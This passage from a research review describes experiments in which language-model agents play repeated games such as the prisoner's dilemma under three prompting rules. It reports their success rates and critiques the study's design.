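- **Predict, then act.** The model first predicts the opponent's next action and then chooses its own. Elif Akata and colleagues devised this prompting method and call it social chain-of-thought.
- **Sampling.** The model names one opponent policy from a list. Simulations then compare several plans against that policy, and the agent follows the best one.

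Kang also proves that agents using an idealised form of the second rule, where they always reply to the single most likely next action, end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the single round if their predictions merge with the truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual defection. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic actions, so two agents using this rule there can't both learn to predict each other.

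Two fresh copies of the model played each game. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which the agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the promotion game, two sellers do well by taking turns offering discounts. In the Samaritan game, a helper decides whether to support someone who can work or shirk. In the lemons game, a seller chooses the quality of a product while a buyer decides whether to buy it.

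Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang ran 20 matches for each game and rule and scored rounds 190 to 200, giving 220 scored rounds per result.

The first test counted a round as a success if the actions matched an equilibrium of the single-round game or a cooperative path chosen for the game. With known payoffs, all three rules scored 100 per cent in every game, except that direct choice scored 0 in the lemons game. The test is lenient, since random actions would pass it half the time in the four games with two actions per player.

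The second test counted only the cooperative path. The prompt described this path and how to respond to deviations, and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. A third test repeated this with noisy private rewards and no payoff table in the prompt. The results are percentages of scored rounds on the path:

| Game | Direct choice, known payoffs | Predict, then act, known payoffs | Sampling, known payoffs | Direct choice, unknown payoffs | Predict, then act, unknown payoffs | Sampling, unknown payoffs |
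|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotion | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

With known payoffs, posterior sampling left the path in one of 220 rounds in two of the games and never in the others. With unknown payoffs, it scored 100 per cent on the lenient test in four games and 90.5 per cent in the Samaritan game, where direct choice scored 69.1 per cent and predict-then-act scored 60.0 per cent.

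Kang attributes the failures of the simpler rules to short-sightedness. This explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that expects cooperation and considers only the next reward should defect. It doesn't fit the battle of the sexes, where every round of the cooperative path is an equilibrium of the one-round game. A short-sighted agent that predicted its opponent correctly would have stayed on the path, so the simpler rules must have failed there for another reason, such as poor prediction.

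The success of sampling depends a lot on the procedure around the model. The model guesses the opponent's policy, but simulations choose the plan. No rule in the comparison let the model reason freely, so the tests don't show how it would play without the simulations. The prompt also supplied the cooperative path, so Kang treats the second test as a test of whether agents can carry out a given plan when they expect their opponent to cooperate. It doesn't show that they would find such a plan on their own.

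In the third test, each agent's list of payoff tables was built around the true one. For every combination of actions, the candidates were the true average reward and eight values up to two standard deviations above or below it, which makes 6,561 tables in a game with four combinations. Under a uniform prior, these tables average exactly to the true table, and an agent in a real market would have no such list.

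Self-play also makes the grain of truth easier to achieve, because both agents run the same model with the same kind of prompt and consider the same kinds of policy. Kang is interested in agents that different companies develop and deploy independently, and their lists might not include each other's policies. The shared list in self-play has a role like that of the shared oracle in the reflective class.

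The experiments also can't confirm a theorem about the limit, because they last only 200 rounds. Sampling's scores of 73 to 79 per cent with unknown payoffs could come from agents that are still converging or from agents that will never do better. The scores are based only on the actions the agents took, so they don't show whether either agent could have gained by deviating. All five games have a pure-strategy equilibrium in their single-round version, so the tests provide no evidence about games like matching pennies.
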